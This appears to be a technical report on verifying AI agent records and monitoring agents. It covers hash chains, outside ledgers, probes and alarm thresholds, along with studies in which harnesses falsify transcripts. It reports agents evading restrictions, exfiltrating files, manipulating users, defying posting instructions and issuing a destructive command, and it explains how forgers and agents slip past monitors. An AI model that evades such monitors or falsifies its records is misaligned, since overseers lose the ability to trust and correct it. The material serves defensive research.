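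Rules about purpose are harder to check. Suppose a firm forbids agents to open customer records for marketing. If an agent opens 500 records and gives "answering questions" as its reason, the log of its queries won't show whether it broke the rule. The firm could instead require every query to include the identifier of an open question from that customer, which software can check. But an agent with such a question to answer could still read the record for another purpose without breaking the new rule.

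## How to tell whether a record is complete and true

The recipient of the disclosed email has reason to doubt the firm's decision record. Someone may have changed "block" to "pass" after the complaint arrived. The harness may never have logged the blocked draft, or it may have logged an approval that nobody gave. The recipient therefore needs to check separately whether the record is unchanged, whether it is complete, and whether it was true when written, because a log can have one of these properties without the others.

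Zhao borrows two terms from an international standard for financial auditing. Occurrence means that the recorded events happened, and completeness means that the record contains every event. Most tools for securing logs establish neither, because they only detect changes to existing entries.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash of the entry before it:

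$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the entry, $H$ is the function that computes the hash, and $\|$ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Even a tiny change to an entry produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same hash. Real hashes typically have 64 characters, but the table uses invented four-character ones.

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Hash | Hash if someone alters entry 2 |
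|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent queries customer table | `0000` | `7c1e` | `7c1e` |
| 2 | rule blocks draft 1 | `7c1e` | `b204` | `e83d` |
| 3 | employee approves draft 2 | `b204` | `59fa` | `1d90` |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "rule passes draft 1". Anyone who recalculates its hash gets `e83d` instead of the stored `b204`. The forger can replace the stored hash, but entry 3 still lists `b204` as the previous hash. If the forger changes that too, the hash of entry 3 becomes `1d90`, and the whole log is consistent again. A computer can do this quickly even for a long log, so the chain exposes the forgery only if someone else has kept the old final hash, `59fa`.

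Removing entries from the end is even easier, since entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without entry 3. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, therefore recommends checking the log against a final hash and an entry count kept elsewhere. The system can also include a secret key in the hash calculation, so that someone who can edit the stored log can't recompute the chain without the key.

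Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey developed this kind of protection in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). They wanted to stop an intruder who takes over a machine from secretly changing the entries the machine had already written. They accepted that nothing could guarantee the truth of entries written after the intrusion.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) computes the chain from hashes of each entry's contents, so a firm can later delete personal data and the chain will still verify. The firm erases the contents, keeps the hashes and adds an entry recording the deletion.

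### Merkle trees

To check that the first of a million entries belongs to a hash chain, an auditor has to recalculate the whole chain. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. Software hashes each event, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. For four events with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, the root is

$$H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)\,\|\,H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)\big)$$

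To prove that event 3 is in the log, the firm supplies the event, $h_4$ and the combined hash of events 1 and 2. The auditor hashes event 3, combines the result with $h_4$, combines that with the hash of events 1 and 2, and compares the result with the root. The proof needs one supplied hash for each level of the tree. A tree of a million events has 20 levels ($2^{20}$ is 1,048,576), so the proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The firm could use this proof to show the recipient that the log contains their email without disclosing anyone else's.

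*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log built on this kind of tree for cases where nobody trusts the party that keeps it. Auditors challenge the logger to prove that particular events are still present and that the log agrees with earlier versions. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) explains that the logger proves this agreement with a consistency proof, which shows that the new tree grew from the old one only by adding entries. Crosby and Wallach's system could log more than 1,750 events per second and answer more than 8,000 audits per second, so speed was not a serious obstacle even in 2009. But the proofs are useful only if someone asks for them and has kept an earlier root to compare.

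### Signatures, timestamps and outside witnesses

A digital signature shows that someone with a particular secret key signed an entry and that the entry hasn't changed since. If the harness holds the key, it can also sign false entries.

A public timestamp shows that a log existed in a particular form by a particular time. The firm sends the latest hash to a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) recommends a safeguard of this kind because people would otherwise have to trust the operator's own log. If the firm had timestamped its log before the complaint arrived, it could not have rewritten the entries about the email afterwards without creating a mismatch with the signed hash. The timestamp doesn't show when the events took place, because the harness could have written the wrong time in an entry.

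An outside witness regularly stores the number of entries in the log and the latest hash. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source package that produces hash-chained logs for such a witness to check. The package's developer, Brian Kuan, says that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the vendor's customers. He is right, although he plans to fund his work by selling a witness service.

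A dishonest operator could also keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to the customer. *NovaFabric* (2026) counters this by having several independent witnesses sign the same summary of the log before anyone accepts it. *HANSARD* (2026) detects missing entries by placing observers outside the agent at five points, such as model calls and tool calls. They number the entries on each channel, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbers, but only on the channels they watch.

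| Mechanism | Unchanged since writing | Complete | True when written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain or Merkle tree | yes, if someone else keeps the final hash or root | no | no |
| Signature | yes, against people without the key | no | no |
| Public timestamp | yes, from the time of the timestamp | no | no |
| Outside witness | yes, up to its last visit | only reveals the loss of entries it had counted | no |
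| Numbering by outside observers | not by itself | on the channels they watch | no |
| A second account by another writer | where the accounts overlap | for whatever reaches the second writer | partly |

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine several of these mechanisms and store the result outside the operator's control. Their recorder logs each action with the rule check, the approval, the effects, the information and code the agent used, and any delegation. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. It then protects the events in four steps:

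1. It links each event to the previous one in a hash chain.
2. After a fixed number of events, such as 100, it builds a Merkle tree from them. Each such group is called an epoch.
3. It combines the tree's root $M_t$ with the result for the previous epoch, $R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$, so that a missing epoch leaves a visible break.
4. It publishes $R_t$ on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that the operator can't rewrite. The events themselves stay private, and the operator can give an auditor the keys to selected ones.

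The researchers generated a log of 10,000 artificial events and tampered with it at ten positions.

| Tampering | Detected with the hash chain | After adding Merkle trees | After adding publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

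The chain missed changes to the final event because no later entry contained its hash. It exposed the other edits because later entries still contained the old hashes. The figures in the first two columns apply only to careless forgers, since a forger who controlled the machine could have recalculated those hashes and the trees. Only the published values would then reveal the change.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing once every 100 events would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself, at the fees they assumed. The recorder adds about 48 microseconds to a typical event. At one event per second, an intruder could rewrite at most about the last 100 seconds of history, which would not yet have been published. Publishing more often reduces this risk but costs more.

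A blockchain is probably unnecessary for the email firm. The researchers recommend one mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed in advance on a timestamping service or a log to trust. For internal audits, they consider it enough to use hash chains and storage that nobody can overwrite, though they didn't test these cheaper alternatives against their system. If the firm loses the events, it can't recover them from the published hash. The researchers also say that completeness isn't one of their goals, since an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry to protect.

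### When an intact log is wrong

Checking a log's signatures and chain can't reveal an event that was never logged. Zhao gives an invented example in which an agent's signed and chained log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. To find out which, the auditor needs another record, such as the gateway's identification of the sending program. Zhao advises buyers who are offered "tamper-proof logs" to ask which record the agent doesn't write.

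Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this limit with real agents. They modified aider, an open-source coding agent, so that it falsified its records during the run. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model had never written, claiming that the agent had rerun the tests and all of them had passed. The harness's hash chain verified on all 28 false records, as it was bound to, because it covered whatever the harness wrote.

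The researchers also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's codex and Google's gemini-cli. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, not even the three with append-only audit logs. In fourteen, the main record of a session either was not durable or could be rewritten or deleted in normal use.

Claude Sonnet 5 scored the frameworks, reading each one three times for each property. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from another company, also scored them and also found none with such a record. The two models disagreed on this property only about aider. DeepSeek gave it partial credit, but human reviewers ruled that it deserved none. Nobody checked the scores of the other fifteen frameworks by hand. The finding is still fairly convincing, because both models had to cite the code they relied on and neither found an exception.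 It doesn't cover closed products such as Claude Code, and a firm that uses one of these frameworks could add an outside record.

Records can also be incomplete without anyone meaning to hide anything. When the researchers ran the coding harness SWE-agent with GPT-5.5, its records lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, across 19 of 28 runs. SWE-agent had rejected 21 of these because the model made several calls at once and 14 because they included a setting it doesn't accept. The other two remain unexplained. SWE-agent reported the rejections to the model but didn't save the rejected calls, so an auditor reading the records would not know that the agent had attempted them, much as the firm's two-entry log didn't show the blocked draft.

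Such gaps may be concentrated in a few products. Of 395 unaltered records from the study's runs, 33 contained an omission or a mislabelled message that could mislead a reader, and SWE-agent wrote 31 of those.

### Can a careful reader detect a false record?

To find out how much readers could learn from a record, Dai and colleagues had five harnesses each attempt fourteen coding tasks twice, for a total of 140 runs. Three models read the records and tried to identify the software fault that the agent had been asked to fix. The models also received the original test failure and the final code changes, neither of which the harness had written.

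For a separate test, the researchers altered copies of 115 records by deleting, changing or adding a passage. They refined these alterations until Claude Sonnet 5 could barely tell which copy was false, even when shown both. They then asked readers to judge one copy at a time. Human volunteers did similar tasks, with different people working on the faults and the alterations.

| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered records | Flagged clean records |
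|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Human volunteers, by majority | 79% | 37% | 10% |

The models were good at naming faults, and the records helped, since none of the models scored above 17% with only the final code. But Claude scored 64% with just the test failure and the code changes, so some of its success came from evidence outside the record. The exact scores also depend on which model marks the answers, with Claude's ranging from 72% to 97% across the three markers. The human figure comes from only 14 runs.

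None of those tested were good at detecting alterations. Gemini caught the most, but it also flagged 42% of the clean records. If one record in a hundred were altered, only about 2% of the records Gemini flagged and 9% of those Claude flagged would be altered ones.

The models also overstated how well their evidence was corroborated. Gemini described 96% of its cited passages as corroborated, but only 41% were under the researchers' rule. For Claude, the figures were 87% and 69%. The rule was lenient, because it accepted tool output that the harness had recorded. Only 16% to 22% of the models' citations pointed to material that the harness hadn't written.

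Asking Claude directly whether a record was faithful helped it detect one kind of falsehood, the invented paragraph. It rejected all 14 of the aider records with that paragraph, apparently because they claimed a test run but showed no output from it. It rejected seven of the 14 with a missing reply, but also five of 13 honest records. A missing message may be harder to notice than an unsupported claim because it often leaves no sign in the record.

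### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose a second account of the run, called a ledger, written by a process the harness doesn't control. A harness must call a model and act on its surroundings, so the ledger covers both. A logging proxy between the harness and the model stores every request and reply. Other software records which processes start, which files change and, in later versions, each process's exit code, a number that shows whether it succeeded. This second part resembles the operating-system capture in AgentSpy.

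The process also copies the harness's record as the harness writes it, so a later edit by anyone will show up. This matters because agents altered transcripts in July 2026. The ledger is hash-chained, and a public service timestamps its latest entry.

Software then splits the harness's record into units, such as one model reply, one set of tool arguments or one tool output, and compares the two accounts in both directions. Going from ledger to record, it looks for anything the harness left out. Going from record to ledger, which the researchers call the reverse check, it looks for anything the harness invented or changed. Applied to the email run, the comparison might find the following:

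| Outside ledger | Harness's record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| model writes draft 1 | nothing | omission |
| model writes draft 2 | the same text | match |
| model writes "I haven't checked the account number" | "I have checked the account number" | rewrite |
| nothing | model writes "The privacy officer agrees" | fabrication |

The software checks whether text matches exactly, not whether it is plausible. Each record format needs 15 to 26 lines of code to split it into units, and most formats need exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes to the record without sending it to the model.

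### How well the comparison worked

| Test | Alterations found | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Aider records falsified during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Held-out records, with exemptions added later | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| New runs with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

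The false-alarm figure for the held-out records is too favourable because the researchers widened the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms occurred because the final tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic has no copy of it. The researchers had already exempted this for one format. Extending the exemption to two more formats, along with a few smaller changes, reduced the false alarms to one.

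They therefore ran a cleaner test, committing every rule and exemption to their code repository before the first run. The comparison found all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. The reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean records. The search for omissions flagged 15 of them, but SWE-agent really had left out the tool calls it reported.

The researchers compared each of 199 clean records with the ledger of a different task. The reverse check flagged every one, so the rules were not too loose to raise alarms.

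The result for the two additional harnesses depends on a correction to the scoring. The original script couldn't read one harness's database export properly, so it didn't count five omissions that the comparison had found. Without the correction, the score would be 47 of 56.

Across all five harnesses, the reverse check flagged none of 140 clean records under the fixed rules. The true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%, which would mean 20 false alarms a day for a firm with 1,000 runs a day. A firm would also have to write and test new rules whenever a harness changed its format. Otherwise, the check might raise more false alarms like the 37 early ones.

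A forger who knows the rules is harder to catch. The researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and had it add one fabrication to each of 100 records. The check caught all 65 fabrications that used new text. The other 35 repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all passed, because the check tested only whether the model had ever produced that sentence. In a stricter version, each sentence in the ledger can account for only one sentence in the record. After a one-line repair, this version caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged two of 21 clean records from the harness cline.

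The model's traffic can't expose a false record if the harness gives the model the same false information. In another experiment, a modified harness changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it, so the false result appeared in both accounts. Checking the exit codes exposed all 11 runs in which this happened and flagged none of 14 ordinary runs. A reader with the whole ledger could still reach the wrong conclusion. In two of the runs, the software remained broken. Claude noticed this when it had only the harness's record, but when it was given the ledger as well, it concluded that the software was fixed.

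### Cost and limits

The information the ledger needs takes up 1.08 times as much space as the records it checks. The researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much space as the records because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the software kept each copy. At that rate, a firm with a gigabyte of records a day would need less than three gigabytes a day for its ledger. The logging proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. Confinement is probably the greater burden, because the ledger is complete only if the harness can't reach a model by another route. In the 84 runs of the main test, the researchers blocked every other connection, and none got through.

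The tests covered only five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each. An agent that works for days, restarts after failures or summarises its own history might produce many more harmless differences between the two accounts. The comparison also can't verify the instructions that a harness writes into its record, and it has only an exit code to check the final tool output against. It missed one rewrite in the main test, which changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in that output.

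A more serious limit for the email case is that the researchers assumed the operator was honest. The firm would run the ledger itself, and the recipient distrusts the firm. The model provider has its own copy of the calls, which can be checked against the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the main test, and each was identical to the ledger's. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. An outsider could make this check only if the firm or the provider released the copies.

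Even an accurate ledger would prove only that the model wrote "Flagged passage removed", not that it had removed the passage. The employee's approval happens in another system, so the ledger would contain at most whatever information about it the harness passed to the model. The approval system's log can serve as the second account of that step, and the mail server's log as the second account of the sending. If the firm also controls both of those logs, checking what it sent still requires the recipient's copy.

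## Finding problems in the stream of records

Even a complete and accurate record of the email run would not have helped until someone looked at it, and nobody had a reason to look until the recipient complained. A firm with thousands of runs a day can't have people read them all, so it uses monitors to pick out the few that a person should see. Monitors are rules, statistical models or language models that read events and raise alarms.

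### Four kinds of monitor

A **fixed rule** raises an alarm when events match a pattern that someone wrote in advance. The content rule in the email run examined one draft at a time. A rule can also cover a sequence of events, for example "alert if an agent emails someone within ten minutes of a blocked draft to the same person". The software keeps a list of blocked drafts and checks each outgoing email against it. This rule would have flagged the disclosed email. Fixed rules are fast, use little computing power and are easy to explain, but they find only problems their writers thought of, as the backdoor that AgentSpy missed showed.

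A **learned baseline** doesn't need a list of bad behaviour. Software measures ordinary runs and flags those that differ from them. The simplest version counts how many standard deviations a run is from the average:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If an email agent reads an average of $\mu = 2$ customer records per run, with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 1.5$, a run that reads 40 has a score of about 25. Such a score could expose an agent copying the customer table, even if no rule forbids the copying. But the disclosed email came from a run with one query and one message, which looks normal. Many harmless runs are also unusual, and the firm has to measure a new baseline whenever it changes the model or the tools. If the agent was already misbehaving when the firm measured the baseline, the misbehaviour will count as normal.

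A **language model** can review the transcript against a written policy. It could detect that the second draft spells out the account number in words, or that an action doesn't fit what the user asked for. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such mismatched actions, including one where an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, and another where an agent tried to alter the structure of a live database. A fixed rule against such commands is hard to write because they would have been fine if the user had wanted them.

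How well a language model finds problems in these records depends partly on which agent it is monitoring. The research organisation METR gave agents a second task alongside their main one and asked another model to detect it (*Progress Report*, 2026). Accuracy varied with the relative strength of the two models. A firm that upgrades its agents but not the model that monitors them may therefore monitor them less well.

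An **activation probe** is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. Only someone who runs the model can use one, usually the provider or a firm that hosts its own copy of an openly available model.

| Monitor | What it reads | Would it catch the disclosed email? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | selected fields of events, in order | yes, if someone wrote a rule about emails that follow a block |
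| Learned baseline | counts, times and sequences of events | probably not, since the run looked ordinary |
| Language model | the transcript and a written policy | quite possibly, if the transcript contains both drafts |
| Activation probe | the model's internal states | only if someone had trained it on similar disclosures |

All of these can examine either single actions or whole runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that agents that work for hours or days need monitoring of whole runs, because every step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something the user would never have approved. The email run is a small example, since the second draft passed a rule that never compared it with the first.

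### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a firm has 100,000 runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it raises an alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it produces

$$10 \times 0.90 = 9 \text{ true alarms and } 99{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 1{,}000 \text{ false ones.}$$

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real, so reviewers have to open about 112 of them for each harmful run they find. Harmless runs are so common that even a small error rate on them produces far more false alarms than true ones. The monitor is still useful, since without it reviewers would have to open 10,000 runs for each harmful one.

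If the firm made the monitor catch every harmful run, reviewers would get one more true alarm a day. If it instead reduced the false-positive rate to 0.1%, they would get 900 fewer false alarms a day, and about one alarm in 12 would be real. When harm is this rare, reducing false alarms first usually makes sense.

The calculation assumes that the monitor judges each run once. Many monitors judge every step, so a long run has many chances to cause a false alarm. If the false-positive rate per step is $p$ and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in a harmless run of $n$ steps is

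$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

| Steps in the run | 1% per step | 0.1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

With 100 steps per run and a 1% false-alarm rate per step, about 63,000 of the firm's 100,000 runs would raise at least one false alarm. To keep false alarms to 1% of runs, the firm would need a rate of about 0.01% per step.

Steps in a real run are rarely independent. An agent that handles medical letters may set off a privacy monitor repeatedly in the same run, while other agents never do. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that if nothing is known about how false alarms cluster, a rate of $p$ per step could mean a false alarm in anywhere from $p$ to $np$ of runs with $n$ steps, capped at 100%. For 100 steps at 1%, that is between 1% and 100% of runs. The firm therefore has to measure false alarms on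 whole runs.

Adding a second stage to Anthropic's automatic reviewer for Claude Code reduced false alarms but let more bad actions through. According to gu-log (2026), which summarises Anthropic's own tests, the first stage flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls that should have gone through, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. The share of bad actions the reviewer missed rose from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases, and from 1.8% to 5.7% in 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

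If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, a harmless session of 100 independent calls has a 33% chance of at least one block. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer's team found a block in roughly 10% of its sessions. The article treats this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. The blocks could equally be false alarms, since at the 0.4% rate a harmless session needs only 26 calls to have a 10% chance of a block. To find out, the team would have to check how many of the blocked actions were harmful.

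### Reading the model's internal states

As a language model processes a text, it converts each token into a long list of numbers and transforms that list in many successive layers. These lists are the model's activations. To make a simple probe, researchers take the lists from one layer, usually near the middle, and learn a weight for each position in the list. The probe's score for a text is

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

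where $x_j$ is the list for token $j$, $w$ is the list of weights, and $n$ is the number of tokens. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results for each token, and averages over the text. Researchers set the weights by training on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless, then choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. The model itself doesn't change. It has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only a little arithmetic.

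*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens failed badly on long inputs. For example, if a harmful request of ten tokens, each scoring 9, is surrounded by 99,990 tokens of ordinary code that score 0, the average is 0.0009, which is below any sensible threshold. The probe selected for further tests computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, which in this example is 9.

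Keeping the highest score creates the same problem as checking every step of a run, because a long harmless input has many chances to produce one high score. One probe that kept only the highest-scoring tokens caught every attack in the long inputs, but it also flagged 82% of the ordinary ones. The selected probe flagged far fewer ordinary inputs. The table compares it with the averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same job.

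| | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long requests flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long inputs missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
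| Combined error | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The combined error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of the selected probe at less than a ten-thousandth of that of a language model. In their full results, both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro have a lower combined error than the probe, although in one place they claim that the probe performs better than language models. Their more modest claim that the probes are comparable to these models is fairer, and still remarkable given the low cost.

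The probe and the language model work best together. In a cascade, the probe has two thresholds. It passes requests that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. When the researchers sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined error was lower than with either monitor alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much to run as Flash also had a lower error than Flash alone. Since the probe costs almost nothing to run, that cascade must have sent Flash only around 2% of cases, if those were of typical length.

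The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and because the researchers found the best cascades by trying different thresholds on the test data. Google has since put probes of this kind into its public Gemini products, which suggests they are practical at scale but doesn't show how accurate they are there.

These probes monitor what users send to the model, rather than what an agent does next. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) come closer to monitoring agents in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*. They trained probes to detect incorrect tool calls by 18 openly available models, each of which attempted 750 short tasks. The probe uses the activations at the last token of the call, so a harness could in principle check the call before executing it.

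Ordinary software checks miss some of these errors. If an agent looks up the wrong customer, for example, the call may still contain a valid customer number. Yeats and colleagues measured their probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Scores were above 0.8 for most models, and about 0.06 higher for the largest models than for the smaller ones. Many of the probes also scored above 0.75 on types of error that were not in their training data. This is promising, because a firm can't collect examples of every mistake in advance. But the tasks were much cleaner than real work, and an AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a firm would have to handle.

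### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

Gao investigated how far a high AUROC can be trusted. A firm has to choose one threshold, and it can tolerate only so many false alarms. Gao allowed false alarms on 5% or 10% of harmless cases, chose the thresholds on separate data, and measured how many of the target cases each monitor detected. In the table, each monitor combines an activation probe with a monitor that reads the text, except in the second AgentDojo row, which uses a probe alone.

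| Dataset and target | AUROC | Detected, 5% budget | Detected, 10% budget | Actual false alarms, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure: high-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| LASR: requests the model will refuse | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo: agent obeys instructions hidden in a tool's result | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, averaging probe | 0.922 | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
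| ST-WebAgentBench: agent fails a web task | 0.871 | abstained | abstained | abstained |

The most striking example is the averaging probe on AgentDojo. At the 5% budget, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the hidden instructions, despite its high AUROC of 0.922. This is possible because AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while the alarm depends only on the top of it. If a few harmless cases score higher than nearly all the harmful ones, a threshold strict enough to exclude those harmless cases will exclude nearly all the harmful ones too.

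At the 10% budget, the combined monitor for AgentDojo had the opposite problem and raised false alarms in 20% of cases. The probe without the text monitor raised them in 18.7%, or 14 of 75. Gao calculates that if the test cases had resembled the cases used to choose the threshold, the chance of so many false alarms would have been less than 0.2%, so the two sets must have differed. A firm could easily have this problem after it connects its agents to a new tool.

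The abstentions follow from a simple calculation. Suppose that a firm sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ harmless cases. If the threshold is too low, so that more than a fraction $\alpha$ of all harmless cases would exceed it, the chance that none of the $m$ cases did so is at most $(1-\alpha)^m$. To be 95% confident that the threshold is high enough, the firm needs

$$(1-\alpha)^m \le 0.05, \quad \text{or} \quad m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

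A 5% false-positive budget requires 59 independent harmless cases, and a 10% budget requires 29. ST-WebAgentBench supplied only 23, so Gao's procedure did not set a threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting this as a false-positive rate of zero would be misleading.

By the same formula, the firm with 100,000 runs a day would need 299 harmless runs for a false-alarm budget of 1%, and 2,995 for a budget of 0.1%. It could collect these within a day, though someone would have to check that they were harmless. The calculation covers only false alarms, so the firm would still need examples of harmful runs to find out how many of them the monitor catches.

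These results may be too pessimistic. On Models Under Pressure, the threshold was much stricter than necessary, producing false alarms in only 2.3% of cases when 10% were allowed. With more than the 69 harmless cases available, Gao might have been able to lower the threshold and detect more. The AgentDojo test was also unusually demanding, because it treated ten attempts at the same task as one case and counted a false alarm if any harmless attempt triggered one. Gao studied only small models, and the AgentDojo test had two fewer harmful cases than the plan required.

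The probes improved detection on two of the four datasets. At the 5% budget on Models Under Pressure, a text-only monitor detected 37.8% of the high-stakes requests, and Gao raised this to 64.2% by adding the probe. On LASR, detection rose from 61.3% to 71.9%. Some of the LASR test requests had also appeared in the training data, but the improvement was similar on the 762 that hadn't. A model computes its activations from the text it reads, so a good enough text monitor could in principle do as well as the probe. A better text monitor might have narrowed the gap, especially on Models Under Pressure, where the one tested looked only at the words used.

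In one exploratory test on LASR, training a probe for low false-positive rates lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at the 10% budget from 77.8% to 81.1%. A similar attempt at the 5% budget made detection worse. A firm choosing between monitors should therefore compare them on whole runs, at the false-alarm rate it can tolerate.

### How OpenAI monitors its own coding agents

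In *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, published in March 2026, OpenAI described how it reviews the coding agents its employees use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most powerful model. For each run, it read everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and reasoning. The more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and that most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups.

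The monitor found agents disguising commands and trying to get round restrictions or upload files to the public internet. It also found agents writing instructions meant to manipulate their users. In one such case, an automated program asked an agent for the time hundreds of times in a row, and the agent began replying with demands that the user delete their login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation, while some readers thought the agent was trying to make the questions stop. Both sides had the transcript, so a monitor that reads everything may still leave people unsure why an agent acted as it did.

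OpenAI said it had not detected any sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance. How reassuring this is depends on how many such cases the monitor would miss. As evidence of the monitor's quality, OpenAI said the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, along with problems they hadn't reported. Matching employees' reports is a fairly easy test, because employees are most likely to report obvious problems. Critics also asked whether a model can be trusted to report on copies of itself. An OpenAI researcher replied that the company checks every run several times with different monitors, including older models, and that testing the monitors against deliberate attacks was a high priority. OpenAI itself reported the coverage and the findings, and judged how severe the problems were.

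The 0.1% of runs that the monitor doesn't cover may be riskier than average if employees build custom set-ups because the standard one is too restrictive.

By July 2026, OpenAI had decided it needed to intervene sooner. During limited internal use of a model designed to work for very long periods, it saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had not predicted. In one case, the agent published its results on a public website, although the user had told it to post them only to the company's internal chat. OpenAI suspended the model and built a monitor that follows the whole run as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent should continue. The March monitor also had the full conversation, so the main change seems to be that the new one can act during the run.

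OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions than before, without giving a number, and that all the misses were of low severity. That rating seems too mild for one of the misses, a command that would have stopped every program the agent was allowed to stop on that machine and failed only because it timed out.

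### Computing cost and delay

Kramár and colleagues say that monitoring every run with a language model as capable as the agent could double the computing cost. A cheaper method is to run a light check on all traffic and a more expensive one only on what the light check flags. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this method to reduce the extra cost of one set of its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%. For a firm that spends $100,000 a month on its models, that would reduce the extra cost from $23,000 to about $1,000 a month. Anthropic says the reviewer in Claude Code also uses few extra tokens for each tool call, and it stopped charging most individual and team users for them in August 2026.

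How much delay a firm can accept depends on what the monitor is for. A monitor that can block an action has to finish before the action happens, so it slows the agent at every step it checks. Fixed rules and probes are fast enough for this, and a language model can be if it reads only a short extract. A monitor that produces cases for later review can take minutes and read the whole run. But a 30-minute delay like OpenAI's would be far too long to stop the email run, which took nine seconds.

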